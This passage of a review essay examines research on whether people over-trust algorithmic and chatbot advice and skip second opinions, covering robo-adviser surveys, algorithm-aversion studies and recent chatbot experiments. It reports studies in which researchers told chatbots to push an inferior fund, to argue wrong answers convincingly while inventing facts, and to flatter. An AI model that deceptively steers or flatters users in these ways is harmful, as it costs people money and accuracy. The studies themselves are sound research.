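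Nobody in the survey invested or lost any money. In the vignettes, a 30% loss would have cost the respondent 4.5% of her savings if she had invested 15% of them, and 18% if she had invested 60%. It is easy to stay calm about losing hypothetical savings. A real client would also see the loss on a statement and might have to explain it to a spouse.

Packin notes that respondents who imagine already having an adviser may be reluctant to give that adviser up because of the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one has it. She concedes that her design does not resolve this problem. But because both groups imagined already having an adviser, the effect could explain the gap only if people became more attached to one kind than the other.

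The article also contains several slips:

- The text gives the follow-up p-value as 0.14, which would not be statistically significant. The appendix gives 0.0014, or 0.14%, and the accompanying explanation shows that this is the intended figure.
- Packin describes the t-test as two-tailed, meaning that it counts gaps in either direction, but the appendix uses the notation for a one-tailed test. If the figure is one-tailed, the two-tailed p-value is 0.0028, which is still small.
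- She refers to respondents who "initially chose" the algorithm, although she had assigned them to it.
- The two regressions cover 777 people, and the text does not explain what happened to the other 23.
- The higher investment appears once as sixteen percent instead of sixty.

None of these slips invalidates the result, but the reference to choice could mislead readers. People who had chosen the algorithm themselves might have returned to it after a loss out of loyalty to their own decision, or because they already liked software. Random assignment, the study's strongest feature, removes that concern.

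### Replies and later studies

The survey establishes something narrower than Packin's thesis. These respondents expressed more confidence in an automated adviser than in a stockbroker, and more willingness to return after a loss. This is evidence against the assumption that people always distrust software with their money. In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Woods argues that people are biased against machines and proposes reforms to reduce the harm, but Packin's respondents tended to favor the automated adviser.

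Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The investment blogger Steve LeCompte wrote one of the few direct responses, *Automation Bias Among Individual Investors*, about a draft from March 2019. He points out that original survey research makes up only a modest part of the paper, and warns that the respondents and their answers may not represent real investors. He also doubts that public intervention against automation bias would work better than letting people correct their own mistakes over time. Packin's survey cannot settle that question because it recorded only a single reaction to a single loss.

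Experiments with real payments support part of her result. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) let participants buy stock forecasts from algorithms, financial experts or peers, and then revise their own forecasts. Participants were willing to pay the most for the algorithm's forecasts, although these were no better than the others and the benefit did not cover the cost. In a second experiment, they kept overpaying even after detailed feedback on the quality of the advice and what they had gained from it. This is stronger evidence of a lasting preference than Packin's follow-up question, because participants had money at stake and could see how good the advice had been. Although they were willing to pay more for the algorithm's advice than for the experts', they relied on both equally when revising their forecasts.

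Eichler and Schwab (2025), in *Differences in Investment Behavior*, showed 165 Americans scenarios with a human adviser, a conversational robo-adviser or a non-conversational one, and found no significant difference in trust. This is weak evidence against Packin's finding because the sample was small. If the participants were divided evenly among the three kinds of adviser, the study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Packin found after the loss.

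*When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?* describes an online study in which 804 people received contradictory investment recommendations from an algorithm and a human expert. The researchers measured whom participants intended to follow and how this depended on their attitudes to each source and their willingness to take risks. Participants received both opinions without having to ask, so this study, too, does not show whether someone with a robo-adviser's recommendation would seek a second opinion.

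## Experiments on trust in algorithms before and after they err

Packin claims that people start out regarding algorithms as better experts than humans, and that they keep deferring to an algorithm after it makes mistakes. Experimenters have tested both claims, mostly in separate studies, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict can be explained by differences in whether participants could see the errors, what they could do instead of following the advice, and whether the adviser could argue for it.

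### Whether people see algorithms as superior experts

Logg and colleagues followed their weight-guessing experiment with others on more subjective questions. In one, 215 people forecast how high songs would rank on the *Billboard* chart. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.37 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.21 when they believed it came from other people. In another, 286 people predicted how much someone would like a potential date, and the weights were 0.38 for the algorithm and 0.26 for other people. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics, recruited partly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, to predict the dating result. On average, the academics wrongly expected people to give the human advice more weight than the algorithm's, by 0.14.

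Participants also preferred algorithms when choosing which forecast to use. In one experiment, their bonus depended on how accurately the forecast they chose predicted a US state's rank by number of air passengers. An algorithm's forecast was the choice of 88% of the group whose alternative was another participant's forecast, and 66% of the group whose alternative was their own. Both groups chose before seeing how well the algorithm or people forecast.

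These preferences are clear, but they are mostly for an algorithm over an ordinary person, and it is reasonable to expect a statistical model to estimate air traffic better than a stranger does. Packin's claim is about experts, and there is less evidence for it. Logg and colleagues mention an experiment by Promberger and Baron in which people imagined being patients and followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. They object that such comparisons are hard to interpret because nobody knows how much weight a single doctor's opinion deserves. That is a good objection to using the experiment to show that people are making a mistake. But a doctor is the right comparison for testing whether people rank software above experts, and in this experiment they did not.

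People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm that had drawn on the estimates of 314 people, and told others that it came from one person picked at random from the same 314. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's 0.24. The researchers estimated that the right weights were about 1 and 0.5, so participants underused both kinds of advice, and the algorithm's more. Professionals underused algorithmic advice even more. When 70 people working in US national security made forecasts, they gave little weight to advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than members of the public who had received the same advice.

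People's preference for algorithmic advice grows slightly when questions are harder. In three experiments reported in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021), 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 people, a much stronger human alternative than one stranger's guess. In the first experiment, participants gave the algorithm about 0.11 more weight on easy photographs and a further 0.036 on hard ones. In the second, each participant received both kinds of advice, and the algorithm's advantage came entirely from the hard photographs.

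The extra effect of difficulty is small, but if people rely more on the algorithm in hard cases, they may pass over a human opinion when it would help them most. A second opinion is most likely to be worth getting in hard cases, provided that the algorithm is also less accurate on them. Bogert and colleagues did not offer participants a human opinion, so it remains a conjecture that people would pass one over.

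Experts can have a lower opinion of algorithmic advice than the public does without it much affecting what they do. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Each physician saw six accurate suggestions and two inaccurate ones. Human experts had prepared all of them, but half of the physicians were told the suggestions came from an AI system and half that they came from an experienced radiologist. The 138 radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, while the other physicians, who worked in internal or emergency medicine, showed no significant difference. The label did not significantly affect how accurately either group diagnosed the patients.

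Inaccurate advice did affect accuracy. Among the radiologists, about 28% got both of the cases with misleading advice wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, about 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Some would have missed these diagnoses without any advice, but it is unclear how many, because the physicians did not record a first diagnosis and there was no unadvised group to compare them with. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that doctors defer especially to machines, since these physicians were about as likely to go wrong with a colleague's bad advice as with a computer's.

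### Chatbots and human advisers in finance

Packin expected people to defer to algorithms most in consumer finance, where researchers have now tested chatbots with money at stake. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants invest a fixed sum in one of two index funds in each of six periods. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Both tracked the same fictitious index, so the better choice depended only on the size of the regular investment, not on luck or risk tolerance.

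Before any growth, an investor who contributes 45 units at a time keeps (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units of each contribution in the first fund and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 in the second. At 100 units, the investor keeps more in the second fund (91.2) than in the first (89.2). The arithmetic is easy once written down, but more than a third of the participants without an adviser chose the worse fund.

The other participants could exchange messages with an adviser before choosing. The adviser was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, another participant, or someone who worked as a financial adviser. The researchers randomly picked a fund for each adviser to promote. They instructed the chatbot to promote its fund and promised the human advisers a commission of £2.50. In one version, investors read that the chatbot belonged to their bank, which might profit from their choice.

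| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot did more good than the human advisers when it promoted the better fund and more harm when it promoted the worse one. A warning about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. It is well established that the chatbot influenced choices more than lay advisers did, but not that it influenced them more than professionals did, because only 200 investors talked to a professional and the difference was at best marginally significant.

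Investors who seemed to understand the choice also followed the chatbot. Among those who had decided to invest 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund unaided, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of these investors may have been right only because they picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which gives the correct answer at those amounts. Someone relying on that rule of thumb has little basis for rejecting a fluent adviser's contrary advice.

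The chat transcripts suggest that the chatbot was more persuasive at least partly because its arguments were better, or sounded better, rather than because investors saw AI as a superior authority. Both kinds of adviser mostly talked about fees, rarely appealed to their own expertise, and exchanged similar numbers of messages with the investors. When Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9, the chatbot averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Allowing for this score cut the chatbot's lead in successful persuasion from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, although 6.3 points remained when the analysis also allowed for other features of the language. GPT-5 mini had also given the chatbot's advice, so it may have favoured its own manner of writing.

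An experiment that varied source labels separately from writing style also gives little support to the idea that people see AI as an authority. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote the same financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and core reasoning constant. Readers saw a correct label, a false one or none. The 285 American participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. They rated AI-style advice as higher in quality and a better fit when its label named another source.

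These participants only rated short texts about other people's finances, whereas those who followed the chatbot made choices that affected their own pay. The human advice also differed, because Kapadia and colleagues wrote a careful planner's answer with the same reasoning as the AI's, while the advisers in the fund experiment typed whatever occurred to them. People may well prefer how a good human adviser writes but still be swayed more easily by a chatbot than by the human adviser they actually get.

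Greubel and colleagues also cite two related results. Merkle found in 2025 that people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that adding a human adviser to AI-generated advice can make customers more willing to follow it. The second result fits poorly with Packin's theory, because if people already regarded the algorithm as the better expert, adding a human should not make them more willing to follow the advice.

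### What people did after watching an algorithm err

The experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name concern a choice between two forecasters. In the first of them, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play a university admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class, from their applications. A statistical model built on the records of past students made the same predictions. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups:

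- One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each.
- Another made no forecasts but saw 15 of the model's, each with the true result.
- A third made 15 forecasts and saw their own, the model's and the true result side by side.
- The control group skipped this stage and saw nobody's performance.

Everyone then moved on to ten more students and earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They could not combine the two or adjust the model's forecasts.

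Relying on the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, against $1.38 for their own forecasts, but those who had seen it perform were much less likely to choose it. The published test statistics imply that the share choosing the model was about 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both the model's and the human forecasts than among people who had not seen the model perform. The same comparison gives gaps of roughly 13 and 16 points in two later studies, in which people ranked US states by air passengers and the human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better.

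Each person in these experiments chose only once, so nobody used the algorithm and then dropped it. The gaps are between people who had seen the algorithm err and people who had not. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, we can infer that seeing the errors caused the gaps. But the experiments do not follow a user who relies on a system for months and then catches it in a mistake.

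People also judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the admissions study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model perform. People's average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own mistakes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After watching the model, people were about equally confident in it and in the human forecaster, and most then bet on the human.

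People were disappointed partly because they had expected too much. In the larger of the air-travel studies, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. People who had seen it perform lowered their estimate to about 15, which was still far too optimistic. These results give Packin's first claim some support from an unexpected source, since people who had not seen the algorithm err expected it to give nearly twice as many perfect answers as they would themselves. They also show how people can be averse to an algorithm and still overestimate it.

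In most of these studies the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own judgement, so they provide little evidence about asking somebody else. The fourth study is closer to Packin's subject. Its 354 participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of one earlier participant, and those who had seen the model err were again less likely to choose it, by roughly 23 percentage points. Seeing an algorithm make mistakes can therefore lead people to rely on another person, even one who forecasts less accurately. But participants could not consult both, and the earlier participant had no expertise in admissions.

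Bogert and colleagues' third experiment measured how much weight people gave to advice from a crowd or an algorithm, without making them choose between the two. Half of the advice about the photographs was exactly twice the true number. Compared with accurate advice, this bad advice lowered the weight people gave to the crowd by 0.11 and to the algorithm by more than 0.14. The larger drop for the algorithm is consistent with algorithm aversion. But the reported coefficients imply that, at least on easy photographs, the algorithm's bad advice still influenced people somewhat more than the crowd's did, because the algorithm had more influence to begin with. Trust in an algorithm can therefore fall further than trust in a crowd and still remain higher, which also complicates Packin's question about returning to an adviser after a loss.

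Dijkstra's work from the late 1990s suggests the opposite. According to Logg and colleagues, participants considering logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" than when they thought it came from a human. An expert system is a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. In a 1999 study, Dijkstra found that people kept this preference even after seeing the system err. These findings conflict less with the forecasting studies than they seem to, because the tasks differed. A forecasting model produces only a number, which can later be checked against the true result. Dijkstra's participants considered an argument and reported whether they agreed with it, rather than staking money on which of two forecasters would do better next time.

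### Language models that are wrong every time

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an adviser that can converse, unlike forecasting models and expert systems. In four experiments, participants answered 30 deliberately tricky two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants in the first two experiments got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

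Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. On the first four, which established the adviser's record, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer. The main measure was how often participants switched to the adviser's side on that last question.

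| Experiment | Participant's confidence on the last question | Did participants learn the correct answers? | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | High, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | High, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | High | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
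| 4, human adviser | High | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and saw the correct answer after each discussion. They learned from the model's record, but not enough. After it had been wrong four times out of four, it still persuaded 61% of them, more than the 40% or so who might have switched by chance given how unsure they were, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. If they had taken its record at face value, they would have done best to pick the opposite of what it recommended.

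The second experiment, with 128 students, left out the correct answers, and a model that had been wrong four times was now just as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Because the two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues combined them in a third, which randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. They also made the test harder. The last question was now the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer to it.

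The headline figures come from this third experiment. Among students who saw the correct answers, 67% gave in to the model that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Among students who did not see them, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. Everyone who gave in had abandoned a right answer, so they count as overreliant even under the strictest definition researchers use.

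Seeing the correct answers protected students from a consistently bad adviser but made them more vulnerable to a good one that erred once. When the model with the perfect record urged students to abandon a correct belief, 67% of those who had seen the answers did so, compared with 38% of those who had not. Chatbots that are usually right are much more common than ones that are always wrong, and on this evidence, the feedback that teaches people to trust them also makes people less alert to their mistakes.

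Discussion greatly increased reliance on advice. In the third experiment, some students received only a one-line message saying which answer was correct. They knew it came from an AI assistant. Overall, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a discussion. The message's past record affected them too. When the correct answers were shown, 25% followed the message if it had always been right and 6% if it had always been wrong. There was no firm sign that discussion stopped people from learning from an adviser's record.

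In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Participants saw the correct answers and were not told which kind of adviser they had. Over all five discussions, they ended up agreeing with the language model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. Both figures overstate the advisers' influence because they include discussions in which the adviser and the participant agreed from the start. On the last question, where the adviser and the participant always disagreed, the model persuaded about 71% of participants and the humans about 48%.

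This is not a preference for software as such, although Jones and colleagues describe it as trusting language models more than humans. The participants did not know what they were talking to, though 94% of those with GPT-5 guessed correctly. The human advisers were members of the public who had to defend an answer the researchers assigned to them, often one they had themselves rejected. The model's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% of theirs. Even when defending the correct answer, the humans made false statements 35% of the time, compared with about 5% for the model. A physics teacher would have been a fairer comparison, and more like the kind of person someone might ask for a second opinion.

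GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants after four correct answers and 55% after a mixed record, while the human advisers' record made no significant difference to how many they persuaded. People may expect software to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its record as a better guide to its future answers. Or the human advisers may have lost the benefit of a good record by explaining correct answers badly.

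Some students in the second experiment never saw the correct answers. When the model disagreed with them in the first four discussions, it persuaded 83% if it was arguing for the truth and 53% if it was not, so they did detect something wrong with the false arguments. Yet on the last question, students with the always-wrong model followed it as readily as the others followed the always-right one. They had resisted particular claims without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

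Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not predict resistance to the model's arguments, but enjoying effortful thinking did. Confidence helped participants keep their correct answers, but it was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

Several features of the experiment probably made the models more persuasive than a chatbot is in daily life. Jones and colleagues told the models to be as convincing as possible and allowed them to invent facts. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and nothing outside the experiment depended on their answers. The researchers also told participants not to use outside sources and excluded the few who admitted doing so. This was necessary to measure the effect of the conversation, but it kept people who were persuaded from checking the models' claims,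 as a careful user would.

### Why the results differ, and what ordinary use is like

People rely less on an algorithm when they can see that it was wrong. The admissions officers saw the true percentile after every forecast, and the students who became wary of the always-wrong model saw the correct answers. Without those answers, the wariness disappears. The photograph task falls in between, because people who have just looked at a crowd can tell that an estimate of twice the true number seems high. In this respect, algorithm aversion and persistent overreliance describe how the same people behave with and without evidence of the algorithm's errors.

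Seeing an algorithm err is not enough to make people abandon it, as Dijkstra's results show, and their response depends on the alternative. People like their own judgement best. In the air-passenger experiment of Logg and colleagues, they chose an algorithm more readily over a stranger's judgement than over their own. The experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues show the same pattern, as far as separate studies can be compared. The forecasting studies therefore probably overstate how readily people would abandon an algorithm if they had no view of their own to return to. The most direct test of Packin's second claim would offer participants an acknowledged expert after they had seen an algorithm fail, and none of these studies did so.

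An adviser that can argue has a further advantage after an error. A chatbot can explain, reassure and flatter, whereas a forecasting model that misses by 20 percentiles provides only its forecast. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, early flattery was associated with success more reliably than any other tactic they coded. This may be why people kept agreeing with Dijkstra's expert systems after errors but became less willing to bet on the admissions model. The studies differ in many other ways, however, so this explanation is only plausible.

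These conditions combine differently in ordinary use. A weather forecast is closest to the admissions experiment, because the error is plain by the next day and the user gets no explanation for it. A driver using a navigation app knows when she arrived but not how long the other route would have taken. A robo-adviser's client sees every loss but, like Packin's respondents, cannot tell from a loss whether the advice was bad. A radiologist has trained judgement to fall back on but may not find out for months, if ever, whether the software was right.

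Chatbots combine the conditions that favour continued reliance. They give arguments for their answers, and people mostly consult them about things they do not already know, so users have little basis for preferring their own judgement or noticing a mistake. Jones and colleagues add that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice is often late and hard to interpret, and that on many historical or personal questions it never comes. Some users do get fairly clear feedback, such as a programmer whose code fails to run or a cook whose cake fails to rise.

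This supports a narrower version of Packin's second claim. People keep following an algorithm after it has made mistakes if nobody shows them the mistakes. When someone does, they usually rely on it less, though sometimes they adjust too much or too little. In many cases, people who seem to forgive an algorithm's mistakes don't know about them, and the remedy is to compare its advice with something else.

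## Experiments on whether people check advice or ask another person

Comparing an algorithm's advice with another source helps only the people who do it. A few recent studies record whether people check a chatbot's answer or say they would consult a colleague. They come closer to testing Packin's claim than the experiments on trust do, but none tests it fully.

### Asking a colleague after using AI

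Chow and colleagues recruited 248 American knowledge workers, mostly analysts, researchers and software developers. All used AI at work at least a few times a week, and the researchers screened out people who distrusted it. Most participants read ten vignettes about preparing a presentation due the same day. The worker had used an AI assistant in eight of the vignettes but not in the other two. After each vignette, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a named colleague's feedback on the task. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a help-seeking score, which gave 2,444 scores in total.

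The vignettes covered four kinds of task. In "assurance" the worker wanted someone to confirm her view of the work, and in "proofing" she wanted comments on the work itself. The other two were brainstorming and searching for information. Using AI lowered the help-seeking score by 0.24 points on average, but the drop varied by task:

| Task | Change in score when the worker used AI | Statistically significant? |
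|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 | Yes |
| Proofing | −0.26 | Yes |
| Assurance | −0.17 | No |
| Search | −0.12 | No |

The drop was not largest for search, even though chatbots are good at finding facts. Participants were already less inclined to ask colleagues factual questions, so AI had less room to reduce such requests. Proofing matters most for Packin's claim, because a colleague who reads work that an AI has already reviewed is giving a second opinion in the strict sense, whereas a colleague who joins a brainstorm mainly contributes more ideas.

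The participants' comments support more than one explanation. One participant wrote that AI would produce better ideas than coworkers, which is close to Packin's view that people see the algorithm as the superior expert. Others said they would still value a colleague's help but would need it less.

Packin's theory also suggests that people would ask another person less often when they hand over the whole task than when they use AI as an aid. Chow and colleagues tested this by varying whether the AI assisted the worker or did the task for her, and found no significant difference. Whether the AI could draw on the company's own documents didn't matter either.

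The score was 0.31 points lower when the worker's conversation with the AI was private than when it took place in a shared workspace where colleagues could see it. About half of the AI vignettes were of each kind, so a rough calculation puts the drop, compared with working without AI, at about 0.4 points for private use and less than 0.1 for visible use. Participants explained that in a shared workspace they would not have to describe the problem from scratch, and that colleagues could see they had already tried to solve it. This suggests that the reluctance to ask comes more from the effort and awkwardness of asking than from a belief that the AI has settled the question.

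These results are all stated intentions, and a worker with a deadline may well skip the colleague she said she would consult. The score also combines valuing feedback with seeking it, so it could fall even if people asked just as often. The first vignette never involved AI, and the vignettes without AI were shorter and simpler. The analysis adjusted for a gradual decline in scores from one vignette to the next, but it could not adjust for any effect specific to the first one.

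A more serious limitation for Packin's purposes is that Chow and colleagues compared using AI only with working without it. Their vignettes included no worker who had already had help from one colleague and was deciding whether to ask another. Any help might reduce the wish for more, so the vignettes would have needed to include human help to show that algorithms discourage second opinions more than human experts do.

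The paper also concludes that junior staff's relationships with colleagues are more vulnerable to AI than managers' are. Its evidence is that junior staff scored about half a point lower than managers on help-seeking. But only 21 participants were managers, and the comparison uses only the vignettes with AI, so managers may be more willing to ask for help with or without AI.

### Checking a chatbot's answer

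Checking is easier to observe than asking a colleague, because researchers can record which web pages people open. *The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or visit any other site, and a browser extension recorded the addresses. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

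The researchers looked for questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. One question was which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a more famous 2006 study of Asian elephants has led several websites to name elephants, and the chatbot did too.

On any given question, more than 60% of participants opened at least one other page. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. There was no detectable difference in how often they checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers. They visited websites somewhat more often when they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot, but that suspicion led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

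People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult other websites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. This is some of the best evidence for the link Packin draws between confidence in an algorithm and failure to look elsewhere. It does not establish which causes which, because the researchers measured trust after the task. Participants who had checked the chatbot's answers and found errors may have trusted it less as a result.

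Checking also did little to improve accuracy. Participants who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, probably in part because websites disagree on those questions. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on questions where they consulted more of them than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore reflect what sort of person uses several AI tools. *The Decision to Verify* also cites five earlier experiments on false news, in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

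Half of the participants used a chatbot that wrote warmly, opening with "Amazing question!" and adding emojis. They checked its answers about as often as the other participants did, but agreed with more of the wrong ones. Frequent checking therefore does not rule out overreliance, because people still have to decide which source to believe.

People probably check advice less often in ordinary life than they did in the experiment, where every page had a search button and participants knew that an extension was recording their visits. Many people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

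Two earlier experiments that the paper describes suggest that people check less when they use AI. Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that people with access to an AI consulted other sources less when answering medical questions, and did worse. Kaiser and colleagues found in 2025 that people using ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people using Google but performed as well. These experiments also had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people check an algorithm's advice less than a person's.

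How much people consult an AI and how closely they read its advice also depend on how they generally make decisions. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. The volunteers could answer immediately, or first reveal ChatGPT's answer and then, if they wished, its explanation. They also completed a questionnaire on "buckpassing", the habit of leaving decisions to others, which included the item "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

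Volunteers with high buckpassing scores looked at ChatGPT's verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for those with low scores. Volunteers who opened an explanation spent an average of about 14 seconds on it, and 0.4 seconds less for each extra point on the 12-point buckpassing scale. Both differences are small, and the difference in how often volunteers looked at the verdict was only marginally significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI.

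Even so, the pattern suggests that some people who defer to AI already deferred to other advisers. A person who always left decisions to her better-informed brother-in-law may now leave them to ChatGPT. She had little inclination to get second opinions before, so she has not lost it by using ChatGPT. Mei and colleagues gave the volunteers no one else to consult, so their study cannot show whether such people ask others less once they have an AI.

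When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, volunteers who looked at it judged 23% of the statements correctly, compared with 57% for those who did not look. When the verdict was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. Part of the gap must come from people looking when they were unsure, but the volunteers clearly did not treat the verdict as just one more opinion to examine.

### Working out the answer oneself

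People can also check advice by reasoning through the problem themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Anyone who doubts a suggested answer can check it in seconds with simple arithmetic.

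In the first of three experiments, 359 people took the test in a laboratory. About a third had no AI, and the rest could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. Those with access used it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8%.

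The second figure is striking, but it overstates the harm the chatbot did. People without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong, so many of those who followed the bad advice would have made a mistake anyway. A better measure is how accuracy changed across all the questions, including those on which participants left the chatbot alone:

| Share of questions answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot gave right answers | Chatbot gave wrong answers |
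|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered participants' accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and correct ones raised it by about 25. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among participants who happened to receive more wrong answers. People who feel surer of an answer have less reason to ask someone else, so the increase in confidence may matter as much for second opinions as the errors do.

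The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

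Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduce cognitive surrender without eliminating it, but there is no sign in the accuracy figures that a wrong chatbot did less harm. Payment and feedback raised people's unaided accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. With a wrong chatbot, their accuracy was about 19 points below that unaided level, compared with a drop of 12 points among participants who got neither. The unaided figures rest on one question per person, and the difference between 12 and 19 may be due to chance.

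The experiment also cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Money may have made people think harder, or the feedback may have taught them that the chatbot was unreliable. The students in Jones and colleagues' study became warier of a consistently wrong chatbot when they saw the correct answers, even though they earned nothing extra for being right, so feedback probably contributed. In the remaining experiment, a 30-second limit per question made people less accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that it made them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

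These experiments recorded people's answers, not their thinking, so "surrender" is a strong word for the results. The chatbot gave a short explanation with each answer. Some participants may have copied a wrong answer without reading the explanation, while others may have read it carefully and found it convincing. Telling people to slow down might help the first group, but the second had already examined the answer and would need someone else to point out the flaw. Online participants were told not to use outside aids, so the study cannot show how many would have sought such help.

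### Saying "I don't know"

People often ask for help because they notice that they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether an available AI answer makes people less likely to admit this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. All participants could decline to answer, and some could also get an answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that was almost always wrong about these details.

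In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could consult the AI. The next three experiments added payment for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Payment? | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
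|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, AI on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, AI on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, AI automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, AI automatic | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

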